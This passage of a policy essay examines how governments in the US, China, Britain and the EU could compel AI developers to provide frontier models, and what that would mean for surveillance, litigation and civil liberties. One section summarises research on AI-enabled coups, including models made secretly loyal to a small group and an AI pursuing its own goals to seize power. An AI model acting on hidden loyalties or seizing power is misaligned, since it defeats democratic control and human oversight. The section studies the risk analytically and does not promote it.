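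In all these disputes, the developer's weakest claim is that the model expresses the company's own views. Evidence for this claim can also hurt the company elsewhere. The more clearly Anthropic shows that it puts its values into Claude, the more easily the Pentagon can say that those values might interfere with a mission, an argument Katsas has already accepted.

### Getting a ruling in time

A company that complies under protest and asks for a temporary restraining order can sometimes get a court to pause the government's action within days. The Supreme Court issued its final ruling in the steel companies' case 55 days after the seizure.

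The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the supply chain risk designation, even after agreeing to expedite it. The June export order lasted only 18 days. Legion sued on the eleventh day and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026), but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A government that withdraws its orders quickly can therefore impose large losses without ever having to defend its legal theory in court.

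The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally lets judges set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or poorly reasoned. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the 1946 law's rules on how agencies make decisions, but not from that law's sections on judicial review. A company can also ask Commerce to adjust a rated order that causes it exceptional hardship, but it must keep obeying the order while Commerce considers the request, unless officials agree otherwise.

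The Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review much more. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the ordinary grounds for review do not apply to export control decisions. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly went beyond their statute, but it cannot win just by showing that they reasoned badly. In 2025, the Supreme Court compared the argument that an agency acted wholly outside its powers to "a Hail Mary pass" because it rarely succeeds. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report would have been excellent under the ordinary rules, but a judge applying the export statute might never have considered it.

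When a company wins, the remedy matters as much as the reasoning. In August, the government asked Lin to return the designation to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force meanwhile. She refused because the designation's errors went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm from the five months in which her earlier injunction had blocked it. Her separate order on remedies set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, according to the law firm Jones Walker. She also issued a permanent injunction, since cancelling those two measures would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. Trump was not a defendant, but a court can block a president's instruction by ordering his agencies not to follow it.

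### Secret evidence and deference

The government often holds the best evidence about a security risk and can keep much of it from the company. Judges may read classified material without the company's lawyers present. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site, and the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. This right would be of limited use to a developer if the important evidence was a classified test of its own model.

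Secrecy can also end a claim. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors said the Navy had withheld information they needed to build a stealth aircraft. The courts could not examine the claim without exposing military secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A similar result would favor whichever side already had the model or the money. A developer that had surrendered its weights could not get them back, while one that had kept them might avoid a claim for breach of contract.

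Even when the evidence is public, judges are reluctant to second-guess predictions about national security. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but, without relying on the classified evidence, gave substantial weight to the government's fear that China could collect Americans' data. But Congress had passed that law after years of investigation, so the case gives less support to an official who acts alone and quickly.

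The two rulings on Anthropic show how much depends on whether a judge looks behind the government's stated reason. Katsas wrote that heated rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging an executive action, and focused on the complaint about the contract in Hegseth's post. Lin treated the same post as evidence of the real motive, and noted that the Pentagon had prepared its supporting memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. She contrasted this with a case in which the Ninth Circuit had upheld a Trump order on federal unions despite some hostile remarks, because the order itself had a legitimate national security basis. Officials who record a specific risk before they act, and limit the order to that risk, would be much harder to beat in either court.

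## What state-only access would mean for citizens' liberties

Most of the people affected by government control of a frontier model would not be parties to any lawsuit about it. Agencies could use the model to watch these people, who might be unable to use it themselves and might never learn what the agencies were doing. An agency can watch people with a model that everyone else also has, so surveillance depends less on exclusive access than on whether the agency has to follow the developer's restrictions or only the law.

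### What agencies may lawfully read

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a judge's warrant first. Courts long held that people give up this protection for records they give a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply that rule to phone location records and held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days of such records.

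The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that obtaining even two hours of a person's location history is a search, because officials can pick those hours from a record of everywhere the phone has been.

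Agencies can avoid needing a warrant by buying similar data. Phone apps collect users' locations, and brokers sell the records to advertisers and governments. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how US Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing history. The government's intelligence office acknowledged in a 2022 report that bought data can reveal "sensitive and intimate information", according to The Spokesman-Review.

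The agencies maintain that *Carpenter* covers records the government compels a company to produce, not records it buys. Courts had not ruled on such purchases when the law review note *End-Running Warrants* examined them in 2023, and *Chatrie* did not settle the question because Google had acted under a warrant. Kagan wrote that the police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, which helps the agencies. Opponents can cite her rejection of the idea that ordinary phone users share their data in a way that lets companies freely pass it to the government.

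Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* reports that Jake Laperruque, a privacy advocate, compares government purchases of records from data brokers to paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The government's best answer is that a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, whereas a broker can lawfully sell the same records to any advertiser. This answer is weaker than it sounds because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

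Agencies need no warrant to read public posts, but the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what they may keep. It bars them from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorises it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. This rule is probably the best statutory objection to a database of people's politics, though the law enforcement exception is broad.

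Agencies also hold messages obtained under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each target. If an American writes to a target, the NSA may collect that message too, and officials can later search the database for the American's name. Courts disagree about whether such a search needs its own warrant. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, an appeals court opinion in 2019 and a New York judge's ruling in December 2024 supported a warrant requirement, while the secret court that supervises the programme rejected it.

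Congress let Section 702 expire in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. In November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden and others opposed renewal without major reforms. The government has a serious case for the programme, saying that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026).

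### The cost of profiling everyone

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Most of the rules above govern how an agency obtains data, not what it does with data it already holds. If an agency buys data lawfully, it could probably build the profiles Amodei warned about, on millions of people and without a warrant.

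In the past, agencies rarely had the staff for large-scale surveillance. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that, before computers, practical obstacles protected privacy more than the law did. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

A rough calculation with invented figures, leaving out the price of the data, shows how much a model could change the cost of profiling people. Assume that each person's records come to 100,000 words. An analyst paid $75 an hour needs eight hours to read them and write a profile, so each profile costs $600, and an analyst who works 1,600 hours a year can finish 200. A model does the same job in ten calls, each covering 10,000 words and costing 10 cents, so each profile costs $1.

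| | 100,000 people | 250 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst hours | 800,000 | 2 billion |
| Analysts needed for a year | 500 | 1.25 million |
| Analysts' pay | $60 million | $150 billion |
| Model calls | 1 million | 2.5 billion |
| Cost of model calls | $100,000 | $250 million |

On these assumptions, the model is 600 times cheaper than human analysts, and it would still be 60 times cheaper if each profile took ten times as many calls. No agency could hire the 1.25 million analysts this work would require, but a large one could find $250 million for the model.

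Profiling on this scale would also produce many false accusations. If 50,000 of the 250 million adults were planning violence, and the model correctly flagged 90 per cent of them but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 45,000 guilty people and about 2.5 million innocent ones. About 98 per cent of the flags would be wrong. Checking each flag for an hour would occupy about 1,600 analysts for a year, slightly more people than the Army used. Officials could save money by skipping that check, but the people wrongly flagged could then end up on a watchlist or face extra questioning at the border. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent.

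Agencies were combining databases before these models existed, but older tools mostly matched identifiers, such as a phone number that appears in two sets of records. A language model can read ordinary prose, use the style of an anonymous post to guess who wrote it, and infer the writer's politics. An analyst could therefore ask which people in a dataset are likely to attend a protest, even if nobody has labelled the data with that information. In a brief in Anthropic's Washington case, the ACLU (2026) warned that such tools can chill speech and lead to discriminatory profiling.

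An agency does not need the best model for much of this. A cheap open model could summarise most people's posts, so Anthropic's refusal could not have prevented mass profiling by itself. A stronger model would, though, make fewer mistakes and find connections that a weaker one misses. The refusal made officials look elsewhere and brought the issue into public view, which a secret order to supply the model might not have done.

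### People left without the model

In Adam Conner's hypothetical for the Center for American Progress, the Republican National Committee becomes a trusted partner before an election and its Democratic counterpart does not. The size of the advantage would depend on the model and the timing. A 13-day head start, as with GPT-5.6, would hardly affect the result if the new model only wrote slightly better advertisements. Two months with a much stronger model just before polling day could matter much more.

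The example is more realistic in computer security. Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, so either party could plausibly ask to join a scheme that helps likely targets find weaknesses in their own systems. If officials admitted only one party, the other would be easier to hack once attackers got a similar model. The favoured party could also use the model to hack its rival, though that would be a crime.

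Favouring one party for political reasons would almost certainly violate the Constitution, whatever Trump's order says about enforceable rights. But the excluded party would have to discover that its rival was on the list and get a ruling before the election. The Hatch Act bars most federal officials from using their office to influence elections, but it does not cover the president. Federal election regulators handled a similar problem more sensibly in 2018, when they allowed Microsoft to offer campaigns and parties free extra account security on a nonpartisan basis.

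State-only access could put criminal defendants at a disadvantage. A prosecutor with a restricted model might search two million pages of seized messages in a day and find the 20 that support the charge. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, but the defence may still need to find, without that model, a pattern that prosecutors never looked for. Defendants have no right to equal tools. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required the state to provide a psychiatrist for a poor defendant whose sanity was at issue, but said the state need not buy everything a richer defendant could afford.

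The defence would have a better argument for access to the model if the model's output were itself evidence, because defence experts would need to run the model to see whether small changes in the question altered the answer. If the model were classified, a judge could order the government to provide a substitute for the secret evidence and could dismiss charges if the trial would otherwise be unfair. A prosecutor could avoid that dispute by using the model only to find leads and presenting the ordinary evidence those leads produced.

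Reporters would have even less protection. If officials said that a model had traced a protest movement to a foreign government, a newspaper might need a comparable model to test the claim. The First Amendment protects the paper's right to publish but gives it no general right to the government's information or tools.

Judges can demand answers from agencies but would have trouble testing them. The surveillance court can appoint outside experts to advise it, including on technical matters. Those experts would need access to the model to check how reliably it separates Americans' messages from foreigners'. If the executive branch controlled the list of approved users, the court would have to ask the agency it was supervising for access, or order the agency to provide it.

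### Checks on secret use

In a June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies not to use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The memorandum also requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution and privacy law, and makes agency heads answerable for their staff's compliance. Like the Pentagon's promise of "lawful use", these rules do little to prevent profiling that the law allows. The memorandum also creates no right that a citizen could enforce in court.

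The memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises Trump for providing no such framework and for mentioning the privacy of "American citizens" when the law also protects many noncitizens. The second criticism is less persuasive, because the memorandum refers separately to constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens. Trump ordered officials to write a more detailed governance policy within 90 days, along with a classified annex.

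Inspectors general can examine secret programmes from inside the government, and they are probably the best existing check on an agency that uses a model nobody else can see. But they depend on the president's tolerance. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. He also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without the quorum it needs for much of its work.

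Congress can change surveillance law but may not be able to tell whether the change worked. It made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, and two years later CyberScoop reported that supporters and critics still disagreed about how to interpret the resulting numbers.

Citizens who sue over surveillance often fail because they cannot prove that anyone watched them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's wartime files because the plaintiffs showed only that the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because lawyers and journalists could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Defendants like Okello Chatrie can get further because prosecutors use the evidence against them. Even so, the Supreme Court did not rule on his location data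 until seven years after the robbery.

Trump argues that the military can be trusted because of its "unbroken chain of command and accountability", which starts with elections. This argument has considerable merit. Nobody elected Amodei, and Anthropic can rewrite its usage policy without asking the public. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can summon a defence secretary and cut the department's budget.

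Voters, Congress and the courts can hold officials to account only if they know what those officials have done. Exclusive access would give the model to the executive branch rather than to them. An elected official is more accountable than a company's chief executive for a decision made in public, but it's much less clear that an official's secret decision is better than a company's published restriction.

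### Could exclusive access help someone seize power?

The most far-reaching objection to exclusive access is that it could enable a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that very advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over an established democracy. It describes three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could make systems that the army later uses secretly loyal to themselves. A small group in a company or government could keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion to itself, and use them to gain power until a coup became possible.

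The AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) begins with how people stage coups without AI. Plotters have always needed the cooperation of others, who could refuse. A coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not attack the parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of those troops, and of the officials who run the country afterwards, plotters would need far fewer willing people.

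The argument about exclusive access holds only if the AI is good enough to give its holders a decisive advantage over a whole state, and if they are well ahead of everyone who might resist them. They must also keep that lead long enough to use it, the AI must obey them, and other people must fail to notice or react in time.

The premise about a large lead looks weak today, because the leading laboratories' models are so close in capability that a government with one company's model would still face rivals with similar ones. Davidson and colleagues would answer that the lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research. A government could also widen its lead by barring every leading developer from serving the public, so exclusive access to all frontier models would be much more dangerous than exclusive access to one.

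The need for physical force is another obstacle to a coup of this kind. A model in a data centre can break into a network or plan an operation, but it cannot occupy a capital, and armed forces still consist mostly of people who can disobey. This obstacle will weaken if armies rely more on autonomous weapons, and hacking could help plotters seize equipment they do not command. It is therefore a better reason to think such a coup is some way off than to think it impossible.

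It is also unclear whether the AI would obey. A developer can train a model to refuse to help with an unlawful seizure of power, but a government that forces the company to remove its safeguards might remove that refusal too. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong warns that plotters would have to trust their AI without enough people to supervise it, which would make it easier for a system with goals of its own to take power instead. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it would make a reckless attempt worse for everyone.

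Private control does not remove the risk. Davidson and colleagues count company leaders among the possible plotters, and a laboratory can use a new model internally for months before outsiders see it. Government access could make a coup by a company harder, because officials would know what the model can do and could prepare defences. That is a good reason to give the state access alongside others, but not to make it the only user. Trump's instruction to buy from several suppliers also helps somewhat, since no single company could then put a hidden loyalty into every system the government uses.

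### Staff who refuse

Employees can refuse too, and the government has little direct power to stop them, since a rated order binds the company and not its engineers. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude prevents the government from forcing an engineer to stay in a job. The amendment allows a military draft, but Congress would have to pass a law to start one, and drafting engineers to retrain a model would be extraordinary.

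An engineer may resign rather than work on a military model. In California, where many AI developers are based, state law generally doesn't let employers stop former staff from joining a competitor. Resigning is harder for staff on work visas, who often have only 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country. Anyone who stays and secretly damages a military model could face prosecution.

Staff who want to refuse the work but keep their jobs have weaker protection. Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason the law does not forbid. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not protect staff from a private laboratory. A company must try to accommodate a sincere religious objection unless doing so would substantially burden its business. Some moral beliefs also count if they play the role of a religion in a person's life, but a purely political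 objection to a Pentagon contract does not. Labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it may not cover a protest about how customers use the product.

In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness left his job after his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. The Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits for following his faith, but it did not require the company to keep him or give him other work.

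Federal law also protects employees of defence contractors who report suspected lawbreaking to an inspector general or certain other officials, but not someone who gives classified information to a newspaper. An engineer who thinks a surveillance programme is lawful but wrong has a particularly difficult choice, because there may be no violation to report.

Staff have more influence when many of them object together. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. In 2024, Google dismissed dozens of workers after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. Google was free to choose in both cases, but a company under a binding order could not cancel the work to satisfy its staff. Employees could stop the work only if so many left that the company could not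 carry out the order. The departure of a few hundred specialists might be enough today, but if AI takes over most of their work, the government will have much less reason to worry about losing them.

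## How China, Britain and the European Union allow it

In 2026, American officials had to fit AI into statutes that Congress wrote for factories and exports. China rewrote its mobilisation law the same year with AI in mind. Britain and the European Union can also give orders to private companies, but few of their powers apply to AI models, and most of the leading developers are based abroad.

### China's peacetime duties

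Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work and keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". An agency could cite that phrase to demand access to a model before its release, or a version with fewer safeguards. Neither article mentions a warrant or an emergency.

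A developer could object that the duty is too general to cover handing over a product. Officials must act according to law and respect companies' rights. Article 17, which deals with property, lets them requisition vehicles, communication tools and buildings or take priority in using them, but it doesn't mention software. Officials must also return what they requisition, pay for its use and compensate for any loss.

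A company would find it hard to press this objection. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law lets companies complain to the authorities about abuse but does not mention a court. China's administrative courts do not hear challenges to acts of state in defence, and the news site Domino Theory describes the judiciary as not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party.

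Since 1 October 2026, Chinese police have been able to inspect internet companies and data processors to check, among other things, whether they give technical support for national security and criminal investigations, according to 中国网's *10月新规来了！这些与你的生活息息相关* (2026). These rules would probably cover a company that runs a chatbot, but they concern help with police work and do not give the police priority over other customers.

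The Data Security Law of 2021 mainly helps officials keep information inside China. A company that sends "core data" abroad without approval faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan and possible closure, the South China Morning Post reported. The law defines data as any electronic record of information, which would cover a file of model weights, but it is unclear whether officials would class the weights as core data. If they did, they could keep a model from foreigners while Chinese customers went on using it. The Commerce Ministry could also do this through its list of technologies that need an export licence, to which it added several AI technologies in 2020.

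### The mobilisation law of 2026

China's legislature revised the National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August, for the first time since 2010. Article 8 of the new text directs the state to develop mobilisation forces in "emerging fields" (人民日报, *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). In a military newspaper interview, Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, counted AI among those fields, and another scholar, Li Weihai, said the law extends mobilisation to data and the allocation of computing power (佟, *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, 2026).

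Most of the compulsory powers apply only once the state mobilises. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilise, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. The revision also added threats to China's "development interests" to the grounds for mobilising. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that Domino Theory cites, thinks this could allow mobilisation short of war. This reading is fair because the phrase could cover a trade embargo.

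Article 49 comes closest to an American rated order. After mobilisation, companies that supply technology, data or software for military production must put that work first. If a drone factory with a military contract used a developer's model to write its control software, the developer would have to serve the factory before its other customers. The article covers the development, production and repair of military goods, so it is less clear whether the developer would also have to prioritise an army unit that wanted the model for its own planning. The state compensates companies for direct economic losses from these military tasks, but probably not for the loss of other customers to a rival.

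The best available wording on requisition is in the April draft, which NPC Observer published as *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026). It covers facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which would include a developer's servers but not clearly its weights. Under the draft, the army states what it needs, and a local government takes the property and issues a receipt. Officials can do this only when state reserves cannot meet the need in time, and they must return the property afterwards and pay fair compensation for direct losses. 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026) reports that a mobilisation office in Nanjing described similar rules under the final law in November.

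The final mobilisation law also allows expropriation, in which the state keeps the property. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, already let the state "expropriate or requisition" property for mobilisation, although Domino Theory presents this as a new power.

None of these articles mentions exclusive access. The draft's chapter on special measures came closest, because it let officials control telecommunications and information networks in the mobilised area. They could presumably use that power to shut down public access to a model while the army kept using it.

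Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argues that the law already treats Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset". Her *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes the duty to prepare as continuous. Some duties do apply in peacetime. Companies must answer official surveys of what they could contribute, and those with assigned military tasks must keep technology, data and software in reserve and hold drills. But no public document shows that Moonshot has such a task.

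### Military use of Chinese models

For over a decade, China has had a policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology useful to the armed forces and military research useful to companies. According to a March 2026 analysis in the army's newspaper, quoted by Hoffman, the military could integrate civilian technology and infrastructure directly into its combat system.

China's army uses commercial models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen army tenders that year had named DeepSeek's models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. An American official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but there was less public evidence for that claim.

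DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army laboratory can download a model without asking the company, as Chinese military researchers did with Meta's Llama. The tenders therefore do not show that DeepSeek was compelled to help the army, or even that it cooperated. An order would be useful only if the army wanted an unreleased model, help from DeepSeek's engineers or a share of its computing capacity. No such order to a Chinese AI developer is publicly known.

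Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials find civilian companies hard to organise. Domino Theory cites researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology who estimated that China's drone industry, which makes about 70 per cent of the world's drones, could meet only 60 per cent of the country's wartime needs. The site attributes the shortfall mostly to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. If officials could use the Intelligence Law to get whatever they wanted from any company, they would have had less reason to write a new law with surveys, reserves and drills.

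The Chinese government has so far been more cautious about its AI researchers than about its models. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese developers have kept publishing the weights of strong models for anyone to download. Officials who wanted exclusive access to one of these models would have had to intervene before the developer published it.

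### Britain: secret notices and the Apple case

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The Home Secretary decides whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers, must approve the decision. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. The government contributes to the company's costs.

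In January 2025, the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice. It demanded a way to read data that users anywhere in the world had protected with Advanced Data Protection, an optional form of encryption that Apple cannot undo. The Washington Post reported the notice in February. Apple could not confirm it, but withdrew the feature from Britain two weeks later and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges refused in April.

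The American government objected too. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice limited to British users, so Apple's refusal, backed by Washington, had only narrowed the demand.

An AI company could receive a similar notice, because the Act defines telecommunications services broadly enough to cover many services that store messages online. The Home Office might order a chatbot's developer to keep the ability to hand over a suspect's conversations. It could not use the notice to obtain the model for an intelligence agency's own work, because a notice can only support surveillance that another part of the Act authorises.

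The lesser-known national security notice fits that purpose better. Under section 252, a minister can require a telecommunications operator in Britain to provide "services or facilities" that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively. A judicial commissioner must approve this notice too, and the company must keep it secret. If a developer counts as an operator, the government could argue that access to its model is such a service, and perhaps that the agency should get priority. This would stretch a law about communications, and no court is known to have considered the argument.

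In a serious emergency, ministers could instead make regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These can allow officials to requisition property "with or without compensation", including a data centre and possibly a file of model weights. Ministers must show that existing laws are inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike down the regulations. No government has used this part of the Act, even during the Covid pandemic.

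Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these powers. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily give it models to test, under non-binding agreements with the government. When the White House asked both companies in September to hold back new models until American officials had reviewed them, the institute had no legal right to demand access.

### The European Union: priority for goods and chips

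The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which took effect in May 2026, gives the European Commission a power similar to those in the Defense Production Act. If the Council, which represents the member states, declares an emergency, the Commission can send companies "priority-rated requests" for goods in short supply. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts. It then receives a fair price and protection from customers' claims.

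These requests are a poor way to obtain access to a model, because they concern scarce goods and access is a service. The regulation also leaves national security to the member states, so it would not suit a defence ministry that wanted a model for military use.

By contrast, once the Council declares a semiconductor crisis, the Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission require certain chip factories in Europe to fill orders for critical sectors, including defence, before others. This applies mainly to factories that have accepted a special status under the Act, or that took public money on this condition. The company receives a fair price, can ask the Commission to reconsider an order it cannot fill, and faces daily fines for disobeying.

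A priority order could secure chips for a government data centre, but not access to the model that runs on them. It might not secure the right chips either, because most of the advanced processors used to train and run frontier models come from Taiwan.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission more direct access to models, but only to supervise them. The Commission can require a developer to give its experts access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, through the developer's servers or by other means, including source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses serious risks, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. They don't entitle any government to use the model for its own work, and the Act does not cover military uses.

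### What member states can seize

France has broader powers than the EU. Since a 2023 reform, its defence code has let the government requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities. The president signs the decree authorising requisitions after a cabinet meeting. The words "any services" would cover access to a model on a developer's servers, and "any person" could include the engineers who run it, whom a US rated order cannot cover. Compensation covers direct material losses but not lost profits. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, can review the decree and suspend it within days.

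The same reform lets the state order companies with defence contracts to do that work first. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced that it had signed a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French developer. The models are to run on French-controlled infrastructure. France therefore obtained by contract much of what a requisition would have given it, and may now also be able to demand priority.

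A recent Dutch case of compulsion involved chips rather than AI. In September 2025, the economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, to take a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. He feared that the company would move its technology and production out of Europe. But Nexperia depended on factories in China, where the minister had no authority. China responded by blocking exports from those factories, and European carmakers began to run short of parts. The minister suspended his order in November.

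### Ordering a foreign developer

Most European governments would face the Dutch minister's problem if they wanted an American model. They have authority over the developer's local staff, its European sales and any servers in their territory, but not over the laboratory that trains the next version. If France seized a data centre that held an American company's weights, the company might delete them or withdraw the encryption keys from abroad. Even if France kept a working copy, it would soon be outdated. Officials would probably do better to requisition the servers and run an open model on them.

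The developer's own government can also forbid what a European government demands. While the American export controls on Fable 5 were in force in June 2026, Anthropic could not have obeyed a French or British order to restore access without breaking American law. It would have risked criminal penalties in the United States to avoid a French or British fine.

Britain is in a slightly better position because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where a minister could serve a notice on the company. But its American parent, Alphabet, could move sensitive work elsewhere, and many of the computers that run DeepMind's models are abroad.

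A large market still gives governments some influence. Few developers would want to give up the EU's market of roughly 450 million people over a reasonable request for testing. That influence is weaker when a government demands exclusive access, because a developer that had to stop serving European customers would lose the revenue that gave it a reason to cooperate.

### Why there are so few orders

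There is no publicly known case in China, Britain or the EU in which a company refused a government's request involving a frontier model and the government left it alone despite having the power to compel it. Without such a case, the lack of public orders to AI developers does not show that governments are holding back, though they may be.

China's army can download many of the best domestic models and buy help with the rest, so it rarely needs to order developers to give it access. The lack of evidence of such orders is also hard to interpret, because a developer that received one could not disclose it. This secrecy does not show that orders exist. But Chinese officials have so many other ways to influence a company, including licences and public contracts, that restraint is the least likely explanation for the lack of evidence.

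The Apple case shows that Britain will use a secret notice when a company can't or won't meet its demands, and the public learned of that notice only through a leak. Developers have mostly agreed to give the AI Security Institute access to their models, so ministers have not had to decide whether to compel them. The European Commission has no power to order a developer to provide a model for a government's own use.

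| Power | What it could obtain | Who decides | Payment | May the company speak? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law | Possibly early access or fewer safeguards | Intelligence agencies | Compensation for property losses | No | Complaint to the authorities; courts unlikely to help |
| China: mobilisation law | Priority for military production; servers; possibly exclusive use | Standing Committee and president; cabinet and military commission if urgent | Direct losses | Not about secrets | Courts unlikely to help |
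| Britain: national security notice | Possibly access or priority, if the developer is a telecommunications operator | Minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Contribution to costs | Only with permission | Investigatory Powers Tribunal |
| Britain: emergency regulations | Servers, possibly weights | King in Council, or a senior minister if urgent | Not guaranteed | Depends on the regulations | Parliament and ordinary courts |
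| EU: emergency act | Priority for scarce goods, if the company agrees | Council, then Commission | Fair price | No general ban | EU courts |
| EU: Chips Act | Priority for chips, not models | Council, then Commission | Fair price | No general ban | EU courts |
| EU: AI Act | Access for evaluation; withdrawal of a dangerous model | Commission | None | No general ban | EU courts |
| France: requisition | Services, servers and staff; possibly exclusive use | President, after a cabinet meeting | Direct losses, not profits | Unless classified | Conseil d'État |

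## Whether governments should have this power, and the limits proposed

No government has openly reserved a frontier model for itself, so the case for letting one do so rests largely on prediction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect such systems from Chinese spies or be trusted to command them. Later that year, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. In 2026, officials made narrower arguments about software flaws, military suppliers and China.

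### Time to repair software

The argument about software flaws has the most evidence behind it. It depends on the assumptions that a new model can find flaws faster than engineers can fix them, and that delaying the model's release would let engineers fix the most dangerous ones. It also depends on attackers being unable to get an equally good model in the meantime, and on developers not delaying release unless the government makes them.

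In a letter of 13 May to the National Cyber Director, members of Congress accepted the first assumption (Rep. Latta's office, 2026). They wrote that existing processes could not handle the number of flaws that frontier AI can find and exploit. But they asked him to give trusted defenders more access to these models, which is close to the opposite of reserving the models for the state.

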